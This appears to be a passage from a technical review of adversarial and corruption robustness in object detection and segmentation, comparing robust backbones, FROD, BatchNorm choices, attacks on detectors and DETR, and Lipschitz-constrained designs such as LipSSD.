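Salman and colleagues gained about one point of AP on PASCAL VOC from a robust backbone, while Awais and colleagues lost about five points of AP50. The difference is most likely due to the budget used in the backbone's adversarial training. A backbone trained with a larger budget starts out less accurate. For example, a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, gets 77.3% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 65.9% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

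Salman and colleagues could choose the best of twelve budgets, and in their classification experiments small budgets worked best on most datasets. Awais and colleagues had only one robust checkpoint and don't report its norm or budget. If it was trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or 8/255, as many public robust models are, its features would be considerably less accurate than those of a network trained with a small ℓ2 budget.

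Yamada and Otani provide some support for this explanation. They took four of the ResNet-50s that Salman's group had trained and published, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and fine-tuned all the weights on COCO and ADE20K. Clean scores on both datasets fell as the budget grew.

Frozen layers probably explain little, because Detectron2's defaults also freeze batch normalization and the earliest layers. The training schedule could matter more, because a backbone that starts with less suitable features needs time to adapt. The two studies used different numbers of passes through the data, and they also used different detectors. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

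The five-point loss is also uncertain. Awais and colleagues give the clean AP50 of an ordinarily trained RetinaNet on PASCAL VOC as 64.8 in one table and 75.2 in another. They also report that a robust-backbone detector with frozen batch normalization reaches 64.1, well above the 59.6 from swapping the backbone alone. These differences matter less for the result under attack, because 0.59 is close to zero whichever of these figures it is compared with.

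### Freezing blocks and updating batch normalization

FROD (Free Robust Object Detection) starts with two changes that add no training time. The first is to retrain less of the backbone. Awais and colleagues trained RetinaNet on PASCAL VOC with zero to four of the robust backbone's four blocks unfrozen. Retraining more blocks raised clean AP50 but lowered robustness. They recommend retraining at most one block.

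The block experiment is better evidence of forgetting than the plain swap. In the plain swap, the attack might have succeeded entirely because of the new layers, which were trained only on clean images. Every run in the block experiment has such layers, so if robustness falls when more of the backbone changes, changes to the backbone must cause at least part of the drop.

The second change concerns batch normalization, or BatchNorm, which rescales each channel of a feature map. For an activation $a$ it computes

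$$\text{BN}(a) = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\eta}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch, and the layer keeps a running average of them for use at test time. Detectors usually train on small batches, which give noisy averages, so most detection code freezes these layers and keeps the ImageNet values.

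Awais and colleagues let the BatchNorm layers update on the detection images instead. AP50 under PGD-10 rose from 10.2 to 20.3, and clean AP50 rose from 64.1 to 67.1. Changes rarely improve both. The frozen-BatchNorm run that scored 10.2 presumably already had at most one retrained block, since the plain swap, also with frozen BatchNorm, scored only 0.59. If so, limiting the retraining and updating BatchNorm each added about ten points.

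Their only explanation is that the statistics depend on the data. A mismatch in scale is one possible mechanism. If a channel has a standard deviation of 1 on ImageNet and 2 on the detection images, frozen statistics give the next layer values about twice as large as those it received in adversarial training, and any perturbation in that channel is also twice as large. Updating the statistics brings both back to the range in which the layer learned to be stable. A channel that varies less on detection images would have the opposite problem, so scale mismatch can't be accepted as the full explanation without measurements of the actual channels.

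The usual advice to freeze BatchNorm comes from experience with clean accuracy. Freezing it may hurt when the backbone is robust, though the evidence so far is one comparison on one detector. Both settings are easy to try.

### Imitation loss and late adversarial training

Awais and colleagues also tried a softer constraint than freezing, which keeps a fixed copy of the robust backbone and penalizes the trained one for moving away from it. With $f_\theta^l$ the output of block $l$ in the trained backbone and $f_{\theta'}^l$ the output of the same block in the fixed copy, the imitation loss is

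$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imi}} = \sum_{l} \big\| f_\theta^l(x) - f_{\theta'}^l(x) \big\|_p .$$

The detector trains on its usual loss plus λ times this term.

With the imitation loss but no adversarial training, AP50 under PGD-10 was 9.3, 9.9 and 9.5 for λ of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, about half of what FROD reaches without the loss. No run used λ = 0 in otherwise identical settings, so the results don't show whether the loss helps.

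There is also a mathematical reason to expect a weak effect. For a small perturbation δ, the features are approximately

$$f_\theta(x+\delta) \approx f_\theta(x) + J_\theta(x)\,\delta,$$

where $J_\theta(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Matching the fixed copy on clean images controls the first term. An attacker exploits the second, and two networks can agree on every clean training image while one of them has much larger derivatives.

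The last component of the full method, FROD-DAT, adds perturbed images. The model trains on clean images for the first 30 of 50 epochs (passes through the training set), then switches to adversarial training with a single attack step per image. The imitation loss remains, but now compares the two backbones on the perturbed image. Starting the adversarial phase later improved robustness up to about epoch 35, although the gain after epoch 30 was small. Training with perturbations that raised only the classification loss gave 25.2 AP50 under PGD-10, compared with 21.6 for the regression loss and 21.2 for both together. Awais and colleagues suggest this is because the backbone's original adversarial training also used only a classification loss.

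The table below gives the full comparison on PASCAL VOC, with accuracy measured in AP50. The one-step column shows results under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step of size ε on the classification loss. MTD-fast is a version of MTD that needs less compute, and TOAT-6 is another form of adversarial training for detectors. Training time is relative to ordinary training and excludes the backbone's ImageNet training.

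| Method | Clean | One step | PGD-10, classification | PGD-10, regression | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1× |
| MTD-fast | 46.6 | 31.1 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 2.78× |
| TOAT-6 | 43.0 | 30.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 13.47× |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 13.47× |
| FROD | 67.1 | 49.8 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 1× |
| FROD-DAT | 64.8 | 53.4 | 25.2 | 41.9 | 1.91× |

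In the table from Awais and colleagues, CWAT scores higher under attack than the free version of FROD, with 22.4 against 20.2. CWAT also leads on COCO, with 14.2 against 12.2, but they write that the free version is better in both cases. The free version does have a much higher clean score than CWAT, with similar measured robustness and no extra training time. FROD-DAT is ahead of CWAT on every measure in the table, and on COCO it keeps 15.3 AP50 under attack.

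PGD-10 is a mild test, though, and may overstate FROD's robustness in particular. Going from one attack step to ten cuts CWAT's score by 31%, from 32.5 to 22.4, but cuts FROD's by 59% and FROD-DAT's by 53%. Scores still falling this fast at ten steps could end up well below 20 if the attack ran for 20 or 100 steps, and the order of the methods might change. The step size isn't reported, which matters because AARD's apparent robustness vanished when Li's group reduced it.

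Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN leave the FROD-DAT RetinaNet with 57.6 AP50, compared with 25.2 under direct attack. This is reassuring, because a defence that merely hid its gradients could easily do worse against transferred perturbations than under direct attack. It is also reassuring that the full method works on Faster R-CNN, where it scores 66.9 AP50 on clean images and 25.0 under attack. The free version scores 16.9 under attack there, a little worse than on RetinaNet.

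### Robustness to noise, blur and weather

The evidence on clean fine-tuning is more favourable for image corruptions than for adversarial attacks, and the two are easy to confuse. Corruptions such as motion blur, fog and compression are usually much more visible than adversarial perturbations, but nobody has optimized them to fool the network.

Yamada and Otani used 15 corruption types. With $P_c$ the score under corruption $c$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ the score on clean images, their main measure is the relative drop,

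$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\tfrac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} P_c}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The comparison covered four ImageNet backbones of similar size. Three were ResNet-50s, one trained ordinarily and two trained on distorted images to resist corruptions, using ANT and DeepAug+. The fourth was Swin-T, a small transformer designed for dense prediction, with no special robustness training. Mask R-CNN served as the detector on COCO and UPerNet as the segmentation network on ADE20K.

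The table below shows the drops, in percent, when the backbone was frozen and only the new layers were trained. Each cell lists COCO first, then ADE20K.

| Frozen backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1 / 49.0 | 44.0 / 29.4 | 21.2 / 17.0 | 17.6 / 25.7 |
| ANT | 21.9 / 17.8 | 39.3 / 23.4 | 17.7 / 13.0 | 16.2 / 25.6 |
| DeepAug+ | 16.4 / 20.1 | 29.3 / 19.5 | 15.5 / 13.0 | 11.3 / 19.1 |
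| Swin-T | 18.0 / 13.6 | 38.2 / 23.5 | 17.9 / 16.4 | 10.1 / 14.3 |

Corruption robustness carries over to the new tasks, even though the new layers were trained only on clean images. DeepAug+ more than halves the performance loss from noise on both datasets. Swin-T does about as well overall and is the best of the four against weather effects.

When Yamada and Otani trained all the weights, both robustified ResNets still had smaller drops than the ordinary one on COCO and ADE20K, so fine-tuning had not erased all of their added robustness. But Swin-T now had the smallest drop on both datasets, although DeepAug+ had been the most robust of the four networks on corrupted ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, a small classification dataset, the ordinary ResNet-50 did better than the robustified networks.

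Their explanation is that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. This is plausible, but the experiment compares only two architectures, with different training recipes, so the recipe may account for some of Swin-T's advantage. Larger Swin models generally had smaller drops, but the largest improved on the medium-sized one only with a bigger pretraining dataset.

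The relative drop can also mislead, because it can shrink while AP on corrupted images, the measure a user would care about, gets worse. Yamada and Otani started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with a corruption method called PRIME, then fine-tuned it on COCO either normally or with PRIME again. Using PRIME in fine-tuning reduced the drop from 22.3% to 21.2%, but clean AP fell from 36.4 to 31.5, which brought AP on corrupted images down from 28.3 to 24.8. On ADE20K, using PRIME in fine-tuning raised mIoU on corrupted images from 28.6 to 30.6.

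### Adversarially trained backbones under corruption

In their sixth section, "Adversarially-trained Networks do not Transfer Robustness to Downstream Tasks", Yamada and Otani measure the same relative drop under the same 15 corruptions. The section includes no attack on any detector or segmentation network, though readers could easily take its title as a finding about adversarial attacks.

The experiment used the four ℓ2-robust ResNet-50s mentioned earlier, with every weight trained on the new task. On ImageNet, the backbone with the smallest budget, 0.1, was the best of the four on clean images and had the smallest drop under corruption. After fine-tuning on COCO and ADE20K, it had the largest drop. Yamada and Otani conclude from this reversal that adversarial training of the backbone doesn't help robustness transfer.

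The backbones with larger budgets, which resist attacks better on ImageNet, had smaller relative drops after fine-tuning, which could mean that some of their stability survived. However, their clean scores were also lower, so the relative drop may again overstate their stability. Either way, the section provides no evidence on whether the finished networks resist attack.

### Gains from pretraining that fade

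Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, found less transfer. They built EfficientDet detectors, which are efficient one-stage models, on three kinds of pretrained backbone. The first had ordinary pretraining. The second used AdvProp, which adds adversarial images to training mainly to improve accuracy. The third used Noisy Student, which relies on extra data and noise. They then fine-tuned on COCO for up to 300 epochs.

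For the larger backbone, AdvProp had improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and reduced the error on corrupted ImageNet images by 6.1 points. But after fine-tuning, the detectors built on AdvProp or Noisy Student did about as well as the ordinary one, and sometimes worse, both on clean COCO images and on COCO-C, a version with the same kinds of corruption that Yamada and Otani used.

The long schedule may be part of the reason, since weights can drift a lot over 300 epochs. But AdvProp backbones aren't robust in the sense used here, because AdvProp keeps separate BatchNorm statistics for clean and adversarial images and uses only the clean ones at test time. The study also did not attack the detectors, so it shows that benefits from pretraining can disappear during clean fine-tuning, but not how quickly resistance to attack does.

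Chen and colleagues responded by moving the adversarial images into fine-tuning. Their method, Det-AdvProp, makes two perturbed copies of each training image, one to raise the classification loss and one to raise the box loss. It then trains on the clean image together with whichever copy gives the larger total loss. The perturbed copies have their own BatchNorm statistics, which the finished detector does not use.

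Det-AdvProp raised the AP of the largest EfficientDet tested from 51.3 to 51.8 on clean images and from 31.4 to 33.7 on corrupted ones. Its perturbations were mostly 1 or 2 brightness steps out of 255, and it was designed to improve accuracy under ordinary conditions. These gains are a reason to think that the fine-tuning stage matters, but they are not evidence that the method defends against perturbations of 8/255.

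### Recent tests with frozen backbones

The usual objection to freezing the whole backbone, that it lowers clean accuracy, is now weaker. *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art detection on COCO with a 100-million-parameter detector trained on top of a frozen backbone. That backbone was trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, and the detection results cover clean and unusual images but not attacks. A frozen robust backbone might still lower accuracy, because its features are less precise to begin with.

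Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared frozen and trainable backbones under attack. They used eight ResNet-50s, seven trained without labels and none trained adversarially. On PASCAL VOC segmentation, the frozen backbones generally scored slightly better both on clean images and under attack. Freezing preserves whatever robustness a backbone has, but these backbones had little. Every network lost roughly three quarters or more of its mIoU, even averaged over a mix of weak and strong attacks. With an ordinary supervised backbone, for example, mIoU fell from 74.2 to 16.5.

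Their classification experiments show more directly what fine-tuning changes. With frozen backbones, the networks most vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be the most vulnerable on new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for attacks computed separately for each image. When all the weights were trained, the correlation was only 0.12. Yet the average loss of accuracy under attack was 49% after full training, compared with 60% with frozen backbones. So fine-tuning may make a clean backbone somewhat less fragile, but a robust backbone has much more robustness to lose.

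Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tested a frozen backbone that did have adversarial training. They started from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet with a method called DeACL. With $f$ the original backbone, $f_R$ the robust copy and $d$ a measure of distance based on cosine similarity, DeACL minimizes

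$$d\big(f_R(x), f(x)\big) + 2\,d\big(f_R(x_{\text{adv}}), f_R(x)\big).$$

The first term keeps the features useful, and the second keeps the features of a perturbed image close to those of the clean one. The backbone was then frozen, and a single linear layer was trained for segmentation on clean images.

They attacked the trained model in two ways, both with 20 steps at 8/255. One attack only pushes the backbone's features as far as possible from their clean values, and the other, SegPGD, uses the segmentation output. The scores below are mIoU for the robust backbone.

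| Dataset | Clean | Attack on features | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 24 | 14 | 1 |
| Cityscapes | 36 | 31 | 3 |
| PASCAL VOC | 51 | 30 | 2 |

The backbone's features resist the attack that resembles their training, but the full network fails completely when the attacker uses the segmentation loss. Forgetting can't be the cause, because the backbone's weights didn't change after adversarial training.

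Other frozen robust backbones might still help, since the DeACL backbone was hardly robust even for classification. With a linear classifier on top, it kept 2% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 23% on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. A backbone trained adversarially on ImageNet labels starts out more robust. FROD reached 20 AP50 with at most one block retrained, which suggests that some of that robustness can survive clean training, at least against a ten-step attack.

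## How heads and feature pyramids bring vulnerability back

Freezing a robust backbone keeps its weights unchanged, but the layers on top can still turn a small change in its features into a wrong output. Part of the explanation is arithmetic that holds for any network, and the rest is conjecture supported by a few experiments, several of them on classifiers rather than detectors.

### Sensitivity multiplies from layer to layer

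A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than $L$ times that amount, with both measured as Euclidean lengths. If the backbone $g$ has constant $L_g$ and the head $h$ has constant $L_h$, then for any perturbation δ

$$\|h(g(x+\delta)) - h(g(x))\|_2 \;\le\; L_h \, L_g \, \|\delta\|_2 .$$

A perturbation $\delta$ moves the features by at most $L_g\|\delta\|_2$, and the head multiplies that change by at most $L_h$. Applying the same argument to each layer bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by the product of the layers' constants, and *LipSSD* uses this form of the bound.

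Suppose the head outputs one number, the dog score minus the background score, and this margin is 4 on a clean image. The backbone has Lipschitz constant 2 and the perturbation has length 0.5, so the features move by at most 1. If the head has constant 3, the margin stays at 1 or above and the detector still finds the dog. Now suppose the backbone stays the same, but clean training gives the head large weights on weakly informative features. This raises the clean margin to 5 and also raises the head's constant to 6. The detector is more confident on clean images, but an attacker may be able to push the margin down to −1.

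The bound is often very loose, because the network's sensitivity depends as much on which features the head uses as on how strongly it weights them. Suppose a backbone multiplies changes in one feature by 10 and changes in another by 0.1. A head that uses only the first feature, with weight 1, gives a network with sensitivity 10, while a head that uses only the second, with the same weight, gives 0.1. Both heads have constant 1, so the bound is 10 in both cases.

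This helps to explain the results of Kowalczuk and colleagues, whose frozen DeACL backbone withstood attacks on its features but not attacks through the segmentation output. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73% under the attack on features and 2% under PGD through the linear classifier. In depth estimation, the root-mean-square error rose from 0.68 to 0.92 under the attack on features and to 1.71 under an attack on the depth output, almost as bad as the 1.79 of an ordinary backbone. An attack through the output can succeed with a small change to the features if the change is in a direction to which the last layer is sensitive. The linear layer isn't the only cause, since a more robust backbone would have kept the features stable in those directions too.

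### What a feature pyramid reads

A ResNet classifier averages its last feature map over all positions before it predicts a label. For a 224-pixel image the map has 49 positions, so a change of 1 at a single position changes the average by only 0.02, and changes of +1 and −1 at two different positions cancel out. Adversarial training on ImageNet therefore penalizes feature changes only if they alter this average. A detection head processes the positions separately, so it receives each change in full.

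The pyramid also uses C2, C3 and C4, which ImageNet training constrained only indirectly, and it spreads disturbances. Because it doubles the resolution at each step by copying values, one disturbed position in C5 reaches 1 position in P5, 4 in P4, 16 in P3 and 64 in P2, even before the 3 × 3 smoothing. Disturbances can also add up. If the values in every backbone map shift by up to 1 and the 1 × 1 convolutions pass these shifts on at full size, P5 shifts by up to 1, P4 by up to 2, P3 by up to 3 and P2 by up to 4. Trained convolutions could shrink or enlarge these numbers.

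The feature pyramid's role in bringing vulnerability back is a plausible conjecture, since nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how perturbations grow through the pyramid. An easy experiment would be to attack a detector and record the relative change at each backbone map and pyramid level, once with a clean backbone and once with a robust one.

Indirect evidence suggests that the pyramid isn't the main cause of the vulnerability. The segmentation network of Kowalczuk and colleagues failed completely even though it had no pyramid, just one linear layer. When three detectors were adversarially trained from the same robust backbone, DN-DETR, which uses a single feature map, kept only about two points more AP50 than the two with pyramids.

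### More than a million scores per image

A detector makes many decisions per image, whereas a classifier makes only one. Li and colleagues resized COCO images so that the shorter side was 800 pixels and the longer side at most 1,333. On an 800 × 1333 image, the five levels of FCOS have grids of 100 × 167, 50 × 84, 25 × 42, 13 × 21 and 7 × 11. With 80 classes at each of these 22,300 positions, FCOS produces 1,784,000 class scores.

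Nearly all of these scores should be low, and a single high score in the background produces a false detection. If an attack pushes one score in a million over the confidence threshold, the detector reports about 1.8 false detections per image. How much this lowers AP depends on their ranking. A false detection that scores below all the true ones doesn't lower AP, but one that scores above the only true detection of its class halves the precision at that detection's rank.

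However, the large number of outputs makes it harder for an attacker to hide an object. *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (2017) points out that the attack has to defeat every proposal that covers the object, since one remaining confident proposal is enough for a detection. The perturbation for one target may also disrupt the perturbation for another. A 224-pixel square covers 196 positions on the stride-16 level of FCOS, so if the attack defeats some of a large object's positions, many others can still detect it. A 32-pixel square covers only 16 positions on the finest level, which may be one reason why small objects are so easy to hide.

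The number of outputs gives an attacker many targets, but it's a poor guide to which attack will work best. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) attacked a Faster R-CNN on driving scenes with four objectives: hiding objects, inventing them, mislabelling them, and causing any kind of error. All four did similar damage. Inventing objects did slightly less than the others, although the number of outputs alone would suggest that it should be easier than hiding them.

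### Attacks on proposals, objectness and box overlap

Several attacks target steps that only detectors have. DAG assigns a wrong label to each correctly classified proposal, then adjusts the perturbation until the detector predicts the wrong label for all of them. RAP attacks the region proposal network. According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), each step lowers the objectness of the proposals and pulls their boxes toward a wrong shape, so that few useful regions reach the second stage. The three main versions of TOG make the detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there, or mislabel objects.

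These attacks all target the detector's outputs, but their gradients still pass back through the backbone, and the backbone seems to affect how well the attacks transfer. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (2018) computed RAP perturbations on five Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones. Each perturbation did far more damage to the detector it was computed on than to the others, while random noise lowered accuracy by less than one point.

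UEA attacks the backbone's feature maps as well as the detector's outputs. It trains a generator to produce images that corrupt these features, mainly in regions where the detector proposes objects. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* predicts that these images will also work against any other detector with the same backbone.

### Detection transformers

DETR is also vulnerable, although it lacks several of these targets because it has no anchors, dense objectness map or non-maximum suppression. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) lowered the COCO AP of a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.0 to 7.0, using ten iterations of PGD on the class loss with a perturbation limit of 10/255. They also designed an attack that raises the box losses, including one based on overlap, at both the intermediate and last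 decoder layers. It lowered AP to 8.4 with less visible perturbations than the first attack.

A newer attack, described in *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), targets the attention scores in DETR's encoder rather than the detector's output. Each position in the encoder computes a score for every other position, which determines how much of that other position's features it takes in. The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and selects the positions inside detected boxes. It then searches for a perturbation that moves the attention scores at those positions toward a corrupted target. One target makes all the scores equal, and another reverses their order, so that each selected position attends most to what it previously attended to least.

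With ten steps at 8/255, this attack lowers the same kind of DETR from 42.1 AP to 0.97, about a quarter of what the strongest earlier attack leaves. It also lowers DINO, a detector unrelated to the self-supervised backbone of the same name, from 56.8 AP to 1.44, compared with 7.3 under the strongest earlier attack. All four corruption targets tested leave the DETR with less than 3 AP.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that attention itself is the weakness. They cite a proof that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so the composition bound gives no global guarantee for such an encoder. But the perturbation reaches the attention only through the backbone's features, and these detectors had ordinary training. An attacker can change the features of an ordinarily trained backbone almost at will, so the encoder may fail only because its input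 is already corrupted. Running the same attack on a DETR with a robust backbone would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Missed objects, background errors and small objects

Li and colleagues studied which errors attacks cause in adversarially trained detectors with robust backbones. They used COCO's analysis tool, which relaxes the scoring rules one at a time. It first stops penalizing poorly placed boxes, then confusion between similar classes, then confusion between any classes, then detections in the background. The gain in the area under the precision-recall curve at each step measures how much that kind of error had reduced the area, and any remaining shortfall comes from objects the detector never found.

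In Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, attacks on the classification loss mainly caused missed objects and background errors. So the detectors failed most often at deciding whether an object was present. ImageNet has no background class, so the backbone's adversarial training never covered this decision, and the head has to learn it from the detection data alone. This may be part of the reason for the failures, but nobody has tested it.

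Accuracy drops most on small objects. The table shows COCO AP for these detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, on clean images and under the classification attack at 4/255, and the share of clean AP that remains under attack.

| Detector | Small objects, clean → attacked | Share kept | Large objects, clean → attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 → 5.6 | 37% | 40.7 → 22.2 | 55% |
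| FCOS | 16.4 → 6.4 | 39% | 40.8 → 22.4 | 55% |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 → 5.3 | 42% | 49.6 → 26.7 | 54% |

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size depends on clean accuracy at that size. Object sizes do rank in the same order on both measures, but small objects also lose a larger share of their AP under attack, so low clean accuracy can't fully explain their low robustness.

One suggestion is that designs meant to help with small objects, such as multi-scale features, stop working properly under attack. On clean images, the two detectors with pyramids lead DN-DETR by 2.5 and 3.9 points on small objects, but under attack the leads shrink to 0.3 and 1.1 points. This fits the suggestion, but the detectors also differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence about the pyramids themselves.

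### Transfer between heads and between backbones

If a perturbation computed on one detector also fools another, it probably exploits something they share. Li and colleagues combined the same three heads with two robust backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T (a newer convolutional network), and trained all six detectors adversarially. They tested each detector on perturbations computed on the others. Perturbations transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone and different heads than between detectors with different backbones. For example, an FCOS with ResNet-50 lost more AP50 to perturbations from the other two ResNet-50 detectors than to those from ConvNeXt-T detectors.

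Similar backbone weights might explain this. The ResNet-50 detectors all started from the same robust checkpoint and updated the backbone at a tenth of the normal learning rate, so their backbones probably stayed very similar. The size of the parts doesn't explain it, because DN-DETR's head has nearly as many parameters as its backbone.

Nazeri and colleagues found the opposite pattern in detectors with ordinary training. They defined the transfer rate as the target detector's AP loss divided by the AP loss of the detector used to compute the perturbation. On COCO, PGD perturbations computed on a DETR with ResNet-50 had a transfer rate of 106% to a DETR with ResNet-101, but only 55% to a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. For C&W, an attack that searches for small perturbations, the rates were 90% and 67%. On the driving dataset KITTI, however, a single-step attack transferred better to Faster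 R-CNN (84%) than to the other DETR (74%).

The two studies changed the parts by different amounts. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, whereas ConvNeXt-T is a different design. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports that perturbations transfer between models with similar architectures, even from detection to segmentation. Training may matter too, because a head trained only on clean images may have weaknesses of its own, while adversarial training removes many of them and leaves the backbone as the main thing the detectors share. The transfer results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because no study has varied the training while keeping the architectures fixed.

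### Hardening the early or the late layers

Li and colleagues offer an intuitive reason why the backbone should matter more than the head. Adversarial noise tends to grow as it passes through a network, so it is best to suppress it early. If the noise is already large when it reaches the head, it is hard to make the head robust through adversarial training.

To test this, they took a ResNet-50 classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes and split it by depth into two parts with about equal numbers of parameters. They trained one part adversarially for 80 epochs and froze the other. Training the shallow part gave 80.6% accuracy on clean images and 38.6% under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. Training the deep part gave 76.2% and 9.9%.

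The gap is large, but the two halves had very different numbers of layers. The last stage of a ResNet-50 holds nearly two thirds of the backbone's parameters, so the "shallow half" contains at least 40 of the 50 layers. This left the deep part few layers to repair the damage. The experiment also did not include a detection head or feature pyramid.

It also differs from the usual use of a robust backbone. The shallow part trained with the frozen deep part already in place, so it could learn to suppress the specific changes the deep part was sensitive to. A downloaded backbone has never been connected to the detector's head. The 38.6% is therefore not evidence that a robust backbone can protect a head trained later on clean images.

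Although a head can undo its backbone's robustness, early layers should matter more because no head can restore a distinction that the backbone has lost. If a perturbed image of a dog and a clean image of an empty street produce the same features, no head can make correct predictions for both. The composition bound doesn't explain this asymmetry, since halving the backbone's constant lowers the product exactly as much as halving the head's.

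### Whether task-specific layers override the backbone

Çağatan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues, suggesting that task-specific components may override the backbone's robustness. On ImageNet, their seven self-supervised backbones generally lost less accuracy under attack than the supervised one. In segmentation and detection, this advantage mostly shrank or became inconsistent.

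The table gives the share of the clean score that the best and worst backbones lost, averaged over all attacks for each task. All the backbones were frozen.

| Task | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 46% (MoCoV3) | 57% (SwAV) |
| PASCAL VOC segmentation | 73% (Barlow Twins) | 78% (supervised) |
| Cityscapes segmentation | 74% (supervised) | 84% (BYOL) |
| INRIA Person detection | 75% (Barlow Twins, DINO) | 85% (SimCLR) |
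| COCO detection | 50% (Barlow Twins) | 67% (supervised) |

The gap between the best and worst backbones is 11 points on ImageNet. It narrows clearly only on PASCAL VOC, to 5 points, and is 10 points on Cityscapes and INRIA Person and 17 on COCO. The main change is in the backbones' order, so the results are better evidence that ImageNet rankings don't carry over than that the backbone stops mattering.

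Even the change of order is hard to interpret, because each task had its own set of attacks, some of them very weak, and the averages depend heavily on which attacks are included. The ImageNet average includes an attack that changes a single pixel and leaves accuracy at 66% or more. In detection on INRIA Person, one attack left every detector with at least 74 mAP, while another left them all below 4.

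More importantly, these backbones had almost no robustness for a detection head to override. PGD at ε = 1, presumably 1/255, lowered the ImageNet accuracy of all eight to 1.5% or less. They differed in how quickly they failed under weak attacks. A detection head could easily hide those differences even if it would not hide the robustness of an adversarially trained backbone.

The study also has the nearest thing to a direct measurement of amplification by a head, though only for classifiers. With $f$ the backbone's features and $l$ the class scores, it computes

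$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\big(1-\cos(l,\, l_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{mean}\big(1-\cos(f,\, f_{\text{adv}})\big)},$$

which compares how far a single-step attack turns the scores with how far it turns the features. A value above 1 means that the scores turn more. On CIFAR-10 with a frozen backbone and a linear classifier, SwAV had a $D$ of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had 1.5 and lost 58%. A regression on $D$ and a similar ratio of lengths explained 56 to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between backbones, but only 5 to 52% once all the weights had been fine-tuned. With eight backbones and two predictors, a high figure is easy to get by chance. The length ratio is also unreliable, because multiplying every class score by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any prediction.

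The two studies don't really conflict, because they tested different setups. Li and colleagues varied the robustness of the backbone and trained the heads adversarially, while Çağatan and colleagues used backbones with little initial robustness and trained the heads on clean images.

Results from other combinations suggest that the head brings vulnerability back mainly when it has been trained only on clean images. In FROD, a detector with a clean-trained head and a robust backbone with at most one retrained block kept about 20 AP50 under a mild attack. Li and colleagues measured 30.0 AP50 under a stronger attack, using a fully frozen robust backbone and an adversarially trained head. The detectors and attacks differ, so the ten-point gap is only a rough indication of the head's effect. A decisive experiment would freeze one robust backbone, train the same head once on clean images and once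 on perturbed images, and run the same attack on both detectors.

### LipSSD

The other way to stop a head from amplifying perturbations is to limit its sensitivity by design. LipSSD rebuilds the SSD detector from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product of the constants, which bounds the network's sensitivity, stays small. Each convolution gets a nearly orthogonal weight matrix, which approximately preserves vector lengths. The activation function sorts values instead of setting negative ones to zero, and most pooling layers compute the Euclidean length of the values they pool. One overlapping pooling layer remains unchanged and has a constant of 3, which triples the bound.

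The constraint applies to the backbone and the class head. The box head is unconstrained because it is unclear how well constrained networks can perform regression. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the convolutions, which improves clean accuracy but loosens the bound.

The table shows AP50 on PASCAL VOC. The models in the first three rows had no adversarial training and were attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The budget was 5 for the last three, and the two marked MTD were adversarially trained with that method. The attacks ran for 40 to 100 iterations.

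| Detector | ℓ2 budget | Clean | PGD, classification | PGD, regression | DAG | TOG, fabrication | TOG, vanishing | TOG, mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SLipSSD | 5 | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
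| SSD with MTD | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

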